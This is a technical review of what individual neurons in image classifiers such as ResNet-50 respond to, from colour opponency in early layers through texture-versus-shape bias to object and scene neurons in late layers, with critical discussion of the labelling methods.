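A neuron is colour-opponent if some hues raise its activation above a baseline and others lower it. Some cells in early primate vision behave this way, for instance responding more to red light and less to green. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) test artificial neurons for colour opponency by showing the network every hue on the colour wheel and comparing each neuron's responses with its response to a black image. They also test for spatial opponency, using greyscale gratings instead of hues, and call a neuron double-opponent if it passes both tests.

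For conv1, the result of the colour test follows from the weights. Let s_R, s_G and s_B be the sums of a filter's 49 red, 49 green and 49 blue weights. If a plain image has colour values R, G and B, the filter's response differs from its response to black by

s_R·R + s_G·G + s_B·B

A first-layer neuron's response to a uniform patch of colour depends on s_R, s_G and s_B, the sums of its filter's red, green and blue weights (leaving out the constants that rescale the pixel values). If all three sums are positive, every hue raises the response, and the neuron isn't opponent. If s_R is positive and s_G is negative, the neuron is opponent because red raises its response and green lowers it. A filter for red-green edges is a borderline case, because the weights on its two sides nearly cancel, leaving the sums close to zero. The test has no margin for small differences, so even a slight imbalance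 makes such a filter count as opponent.

Top-activating images can't show that a neuron is colour-opponent, because they don't reveal what lowers its activation. Rafegas and Vanrell found neurons with two preferred colours, typically red and cyan, blue and yellow, or magenta and green. Harris and colleagues later pointed out that such a neuron may respond to both colours without telling them apart.

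Their results come mainly from small networks trained on tiny images. When the second layer had very few channels, nearly all its neurons were colour-opponent. Harris (2022), in *Human Processes in Artificial Vision*, applied the same constraint to ResNet-50 by adding two convolutions before conv1 and training the whole network on ImageNet. The second added layer had between 1 and 32 channels, and all input to the rest of the network passed through it.

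With a single channel, neither the added layer nor the ResNet's first layer had colour-opponent neurons, and the neurons in the added layer responded to brightness instead. With 32 channels, the neurons he examined in the added layer detected edges between particular colours. The standard conv1 receives red, green and blue directly, so we can't infer from either result how many of its neurons are colour-opponent.

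When Rafegas and colleagues gave VGG-M greyscale images, its error rose from 27.5% to 51.1%, which they took as evidence that colour matters for recognising objects. But VGG-M had been trained on colour images, so part of the rise was probably due to the greyscale images being unfamiliar. In *Anatomically Constrained ResNets Exhibit Opponent Receptive Fields; so What?* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2020), adding layers as narrow as a single channel barely changed ResNet-50's accuracy when the network was trained with them from the start, which suggests that a network can learn to manage with much less colour information.

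### How exactly a pattern must match

A neuron that detects stripes may need a dark stripe at one exact position, or it may accept the stripes wherever they fall. Ordinary feature visualisation can't distinguish these cases, because it produces one striped image for both. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Santiago Cadena and colleagues instead synthesised a set of images for each neuron that were as different from one another as possible while still activating it strongly. Starting from noise, they adjusted the whole set to maximise

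L = Σ y_i + α Σ log P(x_i) + λ min d(x_i, x_j)

Here y_i is the neuron's activation for image x_i, and P is the probability of the image according to a separate model of natural photographs. Including P discourages noise. The last term is the distance d between the two most similar images, measured by the activations they produce in the preceding layer. Using the smallest distance forces all the images apart. If the term used the average distance, half the images could show one arrangement of stripes and half the opposite one, with nothing in between.

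A larger λ gives more varied images but weaker activations. For each neuron, the researchers chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum. They made each image the size of the patch that affects one value in the activation map, so the results describe the neuron at a single position. They then computed two indices from each set:

- The shift index measures tolerance to position. The researchers synthesised an image twice the size of the patch so that crops from anywhere in it would activate the neuron as much as possible. The index is the average activation for these crops divided by the average for the original set. A neuron that accepts stripes at any position scores near 1.
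- The linear combination index measures tolerance to small changes in a shape. The researchers averaged the images in pairs and divided the activation for these blends by the activation for the originals. Blending two sets of stripes can cancel them out, which lowers the index. Blending two slightly different versions of a corner still gives a corner, so a neuron that tolerates such changes scores high.

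In VGG-19, some neurons responded to a texture at any position, while others responded to a shape only in a particular place but allowed small deformations. The study compared them with ResNet-50 neurons from layer1 and the first block of layer2, which cover patches of similar size. Almost none of these ResNet-50 neurons responded regardless of exact position, though many still responded after small changes in shape. The images for the ResNet-50 neurons were also less varied on average.

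Cadena and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, since both networks classify ImageNet with similar accuracy. They suggest the difference may explain why VGG features work better for transferring the style of a painting to a photograph. But the networks differ in several ways, including skip connections and batch normalisation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Skip connections are one plausible cause of this sensitivity to position. A network can build a neuron that ignores position by adding up several neurons that each detect the same stripes at a different position. In ResNet-50, each block adds its input to the result of its layers, so any sensitivity to position in the input can persist in the sum. No experiment in the study tests this explanation.

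The result matters less for descriptions based on pooled activations, because a large striped area will contain the right alignment somewhere, even for a neuron that needs it to be exact. "Stripes" can therefore describe the whole channel well without fully describing its response at a single position. Pooling can also hide the shape a neuron responds to. One VGG-19 neuron responded to a circular pattern in one corner of its patch with rays leading away from it, but an image optimised for all positions at once looked like a field of edges.

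### Named neurons in layer1

Oikarinen and Weng show the labels that automatic methods give to individual neurons at the end of layer1 in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. Their method, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP to score how well each candidate word matches each probing image, then chooses the word whose scores best fit the neuron's activations. MILAN, an earlier method, uses a trained model to caption the images that activate the neuron most.

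| Neuron in layer1 | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | purple | purple and red objects |
| 8 | green | green areas in picture |
| 73 | green | green areas in picture |
| 226 | orange | orange areas in picture |
| 237 | red | red objects |
| 19 | pink | red objects |
| 168 | stripes | horizontal stripes |
| 147 | zebra | spots of the color white |
| 54 | snorkeling | underwater |
| 90 | snorkeling | fluorescent green and blue objects |
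| 251 | snorkeling | green objects |

Oikarinen and Weng selected the neurons with the highest scores from CLIP-Dissect or Network Dissection, so the table shows how the methods perform on the clearest cases rather than on typical neurons.

For most of the colour neurons, the two methods give the same colour and differ mainly in wording. MILAN often adds "objects", although nothing suggests that a layer1 neuron responds only to whole objects. A purple patch of background might activate neuron 0 just as well. For neuron 168, MILAN's description is more specific, but Network Dissection's label, "lined", also fits. The labels for neuron 147 are harder to reconcile. "Zebra" and "spots of the color white" both suggest bright marks with strong contrast, but only "zebra" implies stripes.

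Colour labels may also describe a neuron over a wider range of activations than object labels do. Oikarinen and Weng looked beyond the five images that activated each neuron most, at samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of its activations. Colours and other simple concepts stayed more consistent across these samples, while the images for neurons with more complex labels soon showed only loosely related things. The researchers attribute this partly to the probing set, which has fewer images of each complex concept.

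### Objects in place of simple features

A common error is to label a neuron with an object or scene that tends to appear with the simple feature it responds to, as with "snorkeling" and "zebra". A blue-green neuron responds strongly to underwater photographs, which CLIP matches with "snorkeling", so the word fits the neuron's activations well. CLIP-Dissect works from pooled activations, so it can't distinguish a response to the diver from a response to the water.

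Oikarinen and Weng discuss this error mainly in conv1 of ResNet-152, where people had also described the neurons, and report similar errors in ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect labelled neuron 16 "underwater", though the right answer is probably closer to "blue". The human annotators made the same mistake. CLIP-Dissect labelled neuron 28 "zebra", though the neuron probably just detects stripes. It also missed that neuron 24 responds to white backgrounds, because it is poor at detecting backgrounds.

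A conv1 patch is too small to hold a recognisable zebra, so "zebra" can't be the right label for neuron 28. Patch size is weaker evidence against that label for neuron 147 in ResNet-50's layer1, because a small zebra might fit in its patch. A better test would use images that separate stripes from zebras, such as striped shirts and zebras with their stripes removed.

Network Dissection can make a similar mistake even though it uses position. It labelled neuron 90 "veined", while MILAN described the same neuron as responding to green and blue objects. This may be because colours cover so many pixels that their IoU with a neuron is limited to a low value. "Veined" applies to far fewer images, and if many of those show green leaves, a neuron that responds to green could have a higher IoU with "veined" than with "green".

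## How texture and shape are divided across the layers

When an image's texture and shape suggest different objects, ResNet-50 usually answers according to texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested it on images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and it usually answered "elephant". (ResNet-50 is a CNN, or convolutional neural network.) Such answers often don't fit the common account of image classifiers, in which early layers detect edges and simple patterns, and later layers combine them into the shapes of parts and whole objects. The later layers may contain little information about shape, or the output may make little use of the information they contain.

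### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these images by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds. The textures came from 48 pictures of fur, skin or many copies of one object, such as bottles. Both sets covered the same 16 categories, and the researchers used only pictures that ResNet-50 and three other networks had classified correctly. They then calculated

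shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%.

The formula ignores images for which the network's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Katherine Hermann and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 named the shape for 11.7% of the images and the texture for 48.4%. This gives a shape bias of 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%, which excludes the 40% or so of images for which the network named neither.

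The preference for texture or shape depends heavily on the training images. Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Hermann and colleagues reached 62.2% without paintings by distorting the colours, adding blur and noise, training for longer, and using larger random crops, since a small crop often cuts off an object's outline. These changes lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

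### Estimating shape and texture inside a layer

The cue-conflict test only examines the network's output. To study the layers inside, Islam and colleagues took photographs of single objects from PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, and repainted each one with the same five textures. They then paired images that share either shape or texture. A shape pair is one photograph in two different textures, and a texture pair is two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture.

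If a neuron responds to texture, its activations for the two images in a texture pair should be similar. The method therefore calculates each neuron's correlation ρ across many pairs, once for shape pairs and once for texture pairs. Islam and colleagues justify using the correlation with a bound on mutual information, which measures how much one activation reveals about the other:

MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

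With natural logarithms, the bound is 0 for ρ = 0, 0.14 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.83 for ρ = 0.9. It assumes that the neuron's activations follow a bell curve, which is doubtful after a ReLU has set many of them to zero.

The last step converts the correlations into shares of the layer, using a method from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. The method adds up the correlations of all N neurons to get one score each for shape and texture. A third category, the "residual", covers everything else and is given the highest possible score, N. A softmax then turns the three scores into shares by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by the total.

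Applied literally to a layer of 2,048 neurons, this formula would give almost everything to the residual, because exponentials of scores in the hundreds or thousands differ enormously. The published shares only make sense if the scores are first divided by N. Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision*, write the method this way:

share of shape = exp(r_shape) / (exp(r_shape) + exp(r_texture) + exp(1))

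Here r_shape and r_texture are the correlations averaged over the layer's neurons. Multiplying a share by N gives a number of "dimensions", which papers often describe as a number of neurons.

### The shares from conv1 to layer4

Islam and colleagues estimated the shares at five points in ResNet-50, for a copy trained on ImageNet and a copy trained on Stylized-ImageNet:

| Part (Islam and colleagues' name) | ImageNet: shape | ImageNet: texture | Stylised: shape | Stylised: texture |
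|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (f1) | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| layer1 (f2) | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| layer2 (f3) | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| layer3 (f4) | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| layer4 (f5) | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

In the copy trained on ImageNet, the texture share is larger than the shape share at every stage, though the gap narrows with depth. In layer4, the shares correspond to 349 shape dimensions and 692 texture dimensions out of 2,048. Training on stylised images hardly changes the shares in the first three rows, but it raises the shape share in layer3 and makes it larger than the texture share in layer4. A third copy, trained on both sets of images and then further on ImageNet alone, had shares close to those of the ImageNet copy, with 18.4% shape and 31.2% texture in layer4.

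The softmax always gives shape a share above zero, so the first row doesn't show that an eighth of conv1's neurons encode shape. If a layer had an average correlation of 0.6 for texture pairs and exactly 0 for shape pairs, the three exponentials would be 1.82, 1 and 2.72, and shape would get 1/5.54, or 18%. That is more than the 17.0% in the ImageNet copy's layer4.

A layer whose neurons respond only to texture would get the lowest realistic shape score. Its neurons have a correlation of 1 for texture pairs and, if all combinations of the five textures are equally common, −0.25 for shape pairs. The second correlation is negative because the two images in a shape pair never have the same texture, so a high activation for one tends to go with a below-average activation for the other. With these correlations, the formula gives 12.5% shape and 43.7% texture, almost exactly the result for conv1.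 If Islam and colleagues scaled their scores as Oliveira and colleagues did, 12.5% means that the method found essentially no shape information in conv1.

Changes between rows are still informative, but the shares understate them. Solving the same formula for the correlations shows that, in the ImageNet copy, the average texture correlation falls from about 0.93 in conv1 to 0.62 in layer4, while the average shape correlation rises from about −0.29 to −0.06. In layer4 of the stylised copy, the average shape correlation is about 0.34, so training on stylised images has a larger effect than the rise in shape share from 17.0% to 26.2% suggests.

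### BagNets

Islam and colleagues checked the method on networks that can't use large shapes. These networks, called BagNets, come from Brendel and Bethge's *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). They replace many of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 convolutions with 1 by 1 convolutions, so each value in the last layer depends on a patch at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version. A BagNet calculates class scores for each patch and averages them, so the arrangement of the patches doesn't affect the result.

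BagNets still classify ImageNet photographs well. A BagNet using 33-pixel patches had the correct class among its top five answers for 87.6% of images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 in Geirhos and colleagues' tests. Brendel and Bethge could also see which patches produced an answer. For the tench, a large fish, the evidence often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs hold the fish up.

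| Network, trained on ImageNet | Shape dimensions | Texture dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 349 | 692 |
| BagNet-33 | 284 | 825 |
| BagNet-17 | 278 | 839 |
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 |

As expected, networks limited to smaller patches have fewer shape dimensions and more texture dimensions. But BagNet-9, which can't respond to an outline that extends beyond 9 pixels, still gets 276 shape dimensions. This supports treating most of ResNet-50's 349 shape dimensions as a baseline that the formula produces for any network.

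Geirhos and colleagues also used BagNets to check the stylised images. When they trained and tested BagNet-9 on Stylized-ImageNet, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%, compared with 70.0% when they trained and tested it on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylised images. Repainting therefore removes most of the small local clues but leaves enough larger structure for a network to learn from.

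### What the shares say about single neurons

A share describes a whole layer. An average shape correlation of 0.4 could mean that every neuron has a correlation of 0.4, or that half have 0.8 and the rest have 0. Only the second layer has neurons that specialise in shape, but the softmax gives both layers the same share. For this reason, *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022), which applies the method to video networks, adds a separate measure for single neurons. This measure skips the softmax and counts a neuron as encoding a concept if its correlation exceeds a fixed threshold, so a neuron can encode both concepts or neither.

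Islam and colleagues ranked the individual neurons in layer4 and tested the effect of removing the top ones. They first trained a small add-on network to label each pixel of a photograph with its class, using ResNet-50's layer4 activation maps as input. They then set groups of neurons to zero. In the ImageNet copy, the average IoU between the predicted and correct regions was 50.9% with all neurons present. It fell to 38.0% without the top 300 shape neurons, 37.6% without the top 300 texture neurons and 40.0% without the top 300 residual neurons. These three scores are close, so the ranking doesn't identify a group of neurons that this task particularly depends on in that copy. In the stylised copy, the score was slightly lower without the shape neurons (25.8%) than without the texture neurons (27.9%).

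Islam and colleagues define "shape" as an object's silhouette, while Geirhos and colleagues also include contours inside the object, such as the edge of a cat's leg against its body. Both images in a shape pair come from the same photograph, so they share background layout and object position as well as shape under either definition. A neuron that responds to something in the lower left of the picture could therefore have a high "shape" correlation without responding to any particular outline.

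Network Dissection provides a partial check on the texture estimate of 692 layer4 neurons. Using it, Islam and colleagues counted 499 layer4 neurons whose best Broden label was a texture, material or colour. They attribute the gap to the two methods' different thresholds, baselines and images. With both methods, they found more texture in networks with smaller patches across the deeper ResNets, BagNet-33 and BagNet-17, but the Network Dissection count dropped for BagNet-9. Broden has no shape labels, so the shape estimate of 349 can't be checked this way.

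The two methods give conflicting results for training on stylised images. This training lowered the texture share in Islam and colleagues' estimates but raised the number of texture neurons in Chen and colleagues' dissection. This may be because a network can recognise shapes by combining many neurons that detect lines and simple patterns. Network Dissection would label those neurons as texture neurons, even though they respond to parts of an outline.

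### Shape that the output hardly uses

A separate experiment by Islam and colleagues shows that ResNet-50's activation maps contain a good deal of information about outlines. They froze a network trained on ImageNet and trained a single convolution to predict, from the maps of one stage, either which pixels belong to an object or which class each pixel belongs to. The scores are average IoUs:

| Maps from | Object or background | Class of each pixel |
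|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 44.7% | 4.6% |
| layer1 | 52.7% | 6.4% |
| layer2 | 59.6% | 10.9% |
| layer3 | 70.8% | 33.9% |
| layer4 | 70.6% | 50.9% |

An untrained ResNet-50 scored 48.0% and 6.1% on the two tasks, so the conv1 result is no evidence of learned shape information. After conv1, the outline becomes easier to recover up to layer3, and then the score levels off. Predictions of each pixel's class improve most in the last two stages. Layer3 therefore separates objects from backgrounds about as well as any later layer, but only partly distinguishes what the objects are.

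These results look more favourable to shape than the shares do, probably because the two measures use different information. Predicting an outline requires the full activation map, which records where a neuron is active. The shares treat each channel as one dimension, so they presumably use pooled activations, which don't record position.

Hermann and colleagues tested more directly whether shape information is still present at the end of the network. They recorded a frozen ResNet-50's activations for the cue-conflict images and trained two classifiers on them, one to name the shape and one to name the texture. Each classifier computes only weighted sums of the activations. The classifiers trained on layer4's output identified the texture of 80.9% of the test images and the shape of 66.2%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Accuracy for shape was lower after avgpool.

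A network can classify a picture of a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" while its activations still contain enough information to identify the cat. Suppose one layer4 neuron responds to elephant skin and another to cat outlines, and both have an activation of 4. If fc multiplies the first by 1 for the elephant score and the second by 0.3 for the cat score, the scores are 4 and 1.2, and the output is "elephant". A new classifier trained to name the shape can give the second neuron a much larger weight. In ImageNet training, a larger weight would do little to reduce the error, because cats in ordinary photographs have cat fur, and fur alone is often enough to identify them.

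AlexNet shows a similar loss of shape information near the output. Hermann and colleagues found that shape became harder to decode in its fully connected layers, which come after the convolutions. In Islam and colleagues' estimates for AlexNet, the shape share falls from 21.7% after the last pooling step to 18.0% in the final hidden layer, while the texture share rises from 23.8% to 30.6%.

The decoding figures for ResNet-50 may somewhat overstate how well shape can be decoded. They come from a copy trained on centre crops, which had a shape bias of 28.4%, compared with 19.5% for one trained on the usual random crops. The images are also imperfect. In tests by Geirhos and colleagues, people asked to name the texture instead of the shape were right only 14.2% of the time. The images were also made with style transfer, which uses features from an ImageNet-trained network, so their "texture"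 is partly whatever such networks respond to.

### Disputes over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test exaggerates the role of texture. The texture in its images covers the background as well as the object, so there is more evidence for the texture class. The transferred textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. The people in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

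Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than setting two against each other, and measured how much of its original accuracy the network kept. They reduced texture by blurring fine detail while preserving strong edges, and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid of squares and shuffling them.

| Change to the image | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
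|---|---|---|---|
| Less texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Shuffled, 3 by 3 grid | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Shuffled, 6 by 6 grid | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| No colour | 92% | 95% | 100% |

The finer shuffle reduced the standard network's accuracy far more than the loss of texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on "local shape", the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. The modern recipe reduced this reliance without changing the architecture.

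But the shuffle was the stronger change. Burgert and colleagues found that the texture filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. This difference may explain some of the larger loss from shuffling. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, as they acknowledge. The results are good evidence that ResNet-50 can work without much fine texture, but they don't establish how much it relies on shape relative to texture.

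The studies disagree partly because they define texture and shape differently. Burgert and colleagues count a small patch with an eye or a beak as local shape, but a BagNet can use such a patch too, and many overlapping beaks would be a texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition. All of these results are compatible with a network that relies more on small, distinctive pieces of objects than on whole outlines.

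Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to both the images and the scoring. The usual scoring uses only the 16 categories, even when the network's top prediction among all 1,000 classes is something else. Across a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs, the top prediction matched the shape of a cue-conflict image only 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. Because shape bias is a ratio, accuracies of 8% for shape and 2% for texture give the same value as 80% and 20%.

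The replacement test uses separate images for shape and texture, from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The score for each image is 1 divided by the rank of the correct class among all the network's answers, so second place scores 1/2. ResNet-50's texture preference, which is its texture score divided by the sum of both scores, was 0.49 on these images and 0.77 on the old ones.

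The new test measures how well ResNet-50 recognises texture and shape separately, in classes that Kim and colleagues picked because one cue identifies them well. A value of 0.49 therefore does not show that the network gives the two cues equal weight when they conflict. A network could recognise both equally well and still follow texture on every image of a cat with elephant skin. The new test does, however, cast doubt on some comparisons between training methods. Adversarial training strongly raised the shape preference on the old images but had no significant effect on the new ones.

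The criticisms of style transfer also apply to the estimates inside the network, because Islam and colleagues used it to make their image pairs. If a transferred texture includes pieces of outline, some of what they count as texture is local shape. Oliveira and colleagues applied the same method to the second-to-last layer of 624 ImageNet models and found a correlation of −0.91 between the shape and texture shares. A strong negative correlation is expected, because the three shares must add up to 100% and the residual hardly varies. Models with a larger shape share relative to texture also tended to have a higher shape bias on the cue-conflict images, with a correlation of 0.66. The internal estimate is therefore somewhat related to behaviour, though both measures depend on stylised images.

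How much neurons respond to texture or shape may also depend on how strongly they are active. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) reports that images synthesised to match only a network's strongest activations showed the overall structure of a scene, while those matching only the weaker ones showed local textures. Keeping only the strongest activations also increased shape bias. If this holds for ResNet-50, descriptions based on top-activating images may overstate how much its neurons respond to shape, because they leave out the weaker activations, which encode much of the texture.

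## Middle and late layers: parts, objects, animals and scenes

ResNet-50 seems to rely on small, distinctive pieces of objects, so some of its neurons presumably respond to such pieces. A layer2 neuron takes its input from a patch at most 91 pixels wide, which can fit an ear or a few rows of dots but not most whole animals in a photograph. By the end of layer3, a neuron can in principle respond to an object or a whole scene.

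### Patterns and parts in layer2 and layer3

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons in an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with short phrases. Its method, Describe-and-Dissect, captions the images that most activate a neuron and uses a language model to summarise what the captions share. The paper shows the results next to labels from CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Network Dissection.

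Several layer2 neurons respond to repeated patterns. Neuron 402 gets similar labels from three methods, "dots" from CLIP-Dissect, "dotted" from Network Dissection and "spots of the color white" from MILAN. Describe-and-Dissect gives "blue-themed designs", which doesn't mention dots. Neuron 311 is less clear. CLIP-Dissect labels it "wicker" and Network Dissection labels it "striped", which would both fit a woven or banded surface. Describe-and-Dissect gives "animal and human portraits", which may describe what the photographs show rather than what activates the neuron. The top-activating images for these two neurons come from CIFAR-100, a collection of very small photographs, so larger images might suggest other labels.

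Layer2 neuron 508 responds to polka dots and to metal textures, mostly in black and white. These may be the same pattern, since perforated metal also has rows of small round marks.

In layer3, neuron 515 probably responds to animal ears, according to Bai and colleagues' own reading of its top images. They list it among their method's failures because the automatic label omitted the ears and added that the animals were resting. Neuron 511 responds to elements of interiors, mostly in black and white. For neuron 193, the method produced only "patterned items", a vague phrase it tends to produce when the images have no obvious theme.

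It is hard to tell from a neuron's top images whether it responds to an animal or to one part of it. Neuron 120 in layer3, for example, is active in very small regions of its top images. (The paper does not name the network, but it is probably the same ResNet-50.) Captions written for those regions alone were often wrong, whereas the full photographs clearly showed dogs. "Canine" therefore describes the photographs well, but the neuron may respond to one part of a dog.

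One-word labels also work worst in the middle layers. Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge CLIP-Dissect's labels for 50 random neurons per layer of ResNet-50, scoring a match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5. The average was 0.815 in conv1, 0.550 in layer2, 0.640 in layer3 and 0.695 in layer4. Bai and colleagues described neurons with phrases, and their ratings did not dip in the middle layers. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the phrases 3.54 in layer1, 4.00 in layer2, 4.24 in layer3 and 4.13 in layer4. The two studies used different raters and scales, so only the patterns across layers are comparable. These patterns suggest that many middle-layer neurons respond to something people can recognise but have no single word for.

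### Layer4 after training on objects and on scenes

By layer4, many neurons have labels that name a kind of animal, an object or a setting. *LINE* gives examples from two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365. In this method, a language model proposes labels, an image generator makes five pictures for each, and the neuron gets the label whose pictures activate it most. The table compares the average activation for those pictures with the neuron's 99th percentile, the level that only 1% of real photographs exceed.

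| Training set | Neuron | Best label in LINE | Second label | CLIP-Dissect | Activation for best label | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1388 | chameleon | African chameleon | lizard | 4.18 | 2.81 |
| ImageNet | 1703 | terrapin | boa constrictor | python | 2.85 | 2.46 |
| ImageNet | 153 | street sign | table lamp | lamps | 2.98 | 1.82 |
| ImageNet | 1277 | geyser | oxygen mask | fountains | 3.77 | 2.23 |
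| Places365 | 2038 | dam | arched dam | dams | 1.28 | 1.01 |
| Places365 | 1543 | suspension bridge | chainlink fence | bridging | 4.20 | 1.76 |
| Places365 | 1519 | trolleybus | streetcar | depot | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Places365 | 1270 | marsh bird species | dowitcher | juvenile | 2.27 | 1.73 |
| Places365 | 1364 | miniskirt | washbasin | bathroom | 1.28 | 1.57 |

Some of these neurons respond mainly to one narrow category, as neuron 1388 does to chameleons. Others seem to respond to more than their best label covers. Neuron 1703 responds about as strongly to pictures of boa constrictors (2.82) as to terrapins, so it may detect scaly skin or reptiles in general. Neuron 1277 responds to geysers and, less strongly, to oxygen masks, and it is harder to find one description that fits both.

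The training set visibly affects which labels the neurons get. *LINE* shows 12 randomly chosen layer4 or avgpool neurons from the ImageNet copy, and seven of their best labels are animals, including a ptarmigan, a peacock and two breeds of dog. Only two of the ten different neurons it shows from the Places365 copy have animal labels. Most of the other labels are structures or vehicles, such as a totem pole, a dam, a suspension bridge and a bullet train. This fits the tasks, since about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are animals, while the Places365 classes are all scenes. But 22 neurons are too few to estimate how common each type is.

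The labels for the Places365 copy may also make the two networks look more alike than they are, because the search always begins with ImageNet class names, even when the network has learned scenes. For example, the method labelled neuron 1364 "miniskirt", although pictures of miniskirts activate it less than the top 1% of real photographs do. CLIP-Dissect's label, "bathroom", fits better with the second label, "washbasin", and bathrooms are the kind of setting that a scene classifier has to recognise.

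A single neuron can also respond to both objects and settings. For neuron 1255 in the Places365 copy, "dumbbell" scored 0.72 and "barbell" 0.62, but "weightlifting" scored 1.46. Pictures of weightlifting usually include a person and a gym as well as the equipment, so the neuron may respond to the whole setting. "Pool table" scored 0.88, which suggests that the neuron also responds to recreation rooms or flat surfaces.

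Networks trained on ImageNet can also have neurons for settings. Besides neuron 1277, *LINE* includes an ImageNet neuron labeled "geyser", "headland" and, by CLIP-Dissect, "coastline". Oikarinen and Weng mention late neurons in their ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 labeled "graduating" and "nursery", which probably help the network recognize classes like academic gowns and cradles.

ResNet-18 also has scene neurons. In the last stage of a copy trained on Places365, CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection both label neurons 285 and 432 as attics. Neuron 453 responds to cars, and neuron 483 has the labels "kayaking" and "water". Oikarinen and Weng chose these as the network's most interpretable neurons, so they are easier to interpret than average. *LINE* gives neuron 285 the label "studio couch", again an ImageNet object instead of a room.

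Longer training on the same images may make late neurons more specific. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* compares two ImageNet-trained copies of ResNet-50. In the less trained copy, a mop-like texture helps identify both mops and Komondors, a dog breed with a corded white coat. The more trained copy has a separate feature for the dog. A neuron labeled "mop" in the less trained copy would therefore also help identify Komondors.

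Editing photographs gives more direct evidence that an object matters to a neuron. *LINE* used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from Places365 photographs and leave the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of avgpool neuron 1564 to nearly zero, and removing a steam train did the same for neuron 549, so neither neuron responds only to the surroundings. The test is not yet reliable enough to run without human supervision, because the model sometimes leaves the object in place, alters something else or changes the image's resolution, and a change in resolution can lower activations by itself.

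### From layer4 to the class scores

Every class score is a weighted sum of the 2,048 avgpool values:

score_c = Σ w_cj · a_j + b_c

Here a_j is the value of neuron j, w_cj is its weight for class c, and b_c is a constant. A large positive weight raises the class score whenever the neuron is active, so we would expect a neuron with a large positive weight for "sea lion" to respond to sea lions, or at least to something found in pictures of them.

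Oikarinen and Weng tested this on the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. They used a sentence-embedding model to measure how similar CLIP-Dissect's label for each layer4 neuron was to the name of each class. They then compared this similarity with the weight between the neuron and the class. The correlation was r = 0.120 across all pairs, just over 2 million, and r = 0.258 among the 50,000 pairs with the highest weights, about 50 per class on average. For the three highest weights, the neuron's label and the class name had nearly the same meaning.

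The relationship between weight and similarity is statistically significant (p < 10⁻³⁰⁰), but with 2 million pairs even a tiny correlation would be. It is a very weak guide to any single neuron. Based on the squared correlations, weight accounts for 1.4% of the variation in similarity over all pairs and 6.7% among the top 50,000. If both quantities followed bell curves, a pair with an above-median weight would have an above-median similarity 54% of the time, or 58% within the top group, compared with 50% by chance.

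Part of this weakness comes from the measurement. Some neuron labels are wrong, which pulls the correlation towards zero. Word similarity also misses visual connections. A mop neuron with a large weight for "Komondor" would count against the rule, although the dog's corded coat looks like a mop.

In a second test, Oikarinen and Weng found the neuron that contributed most to the predicted class for each image, measured by w_cj · a_j, and then chose the class name closest to that neuron's label. This gave the right class for only 10.28% of images, but guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the labels carry some information about the output. Labels from Network Dissection gave the right class for 3.36% of images and labels from MILAN for 2.31%, so the result depends on the labels as well as the network.

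### The dispute over "object detectors"

Researchers often call neurons like these object detectors. Bolei Zhou and others popularised the term in 2015 with a study of networks trained on objects and on scenes. They took the 60 images that activated a neuron most and asked people what the active patches showed. If more than 75% showed the same kind of object, they counted the neuron as a detector for it. Network Dissection later used the word "detector" for neurons that pass its IoU threshold.

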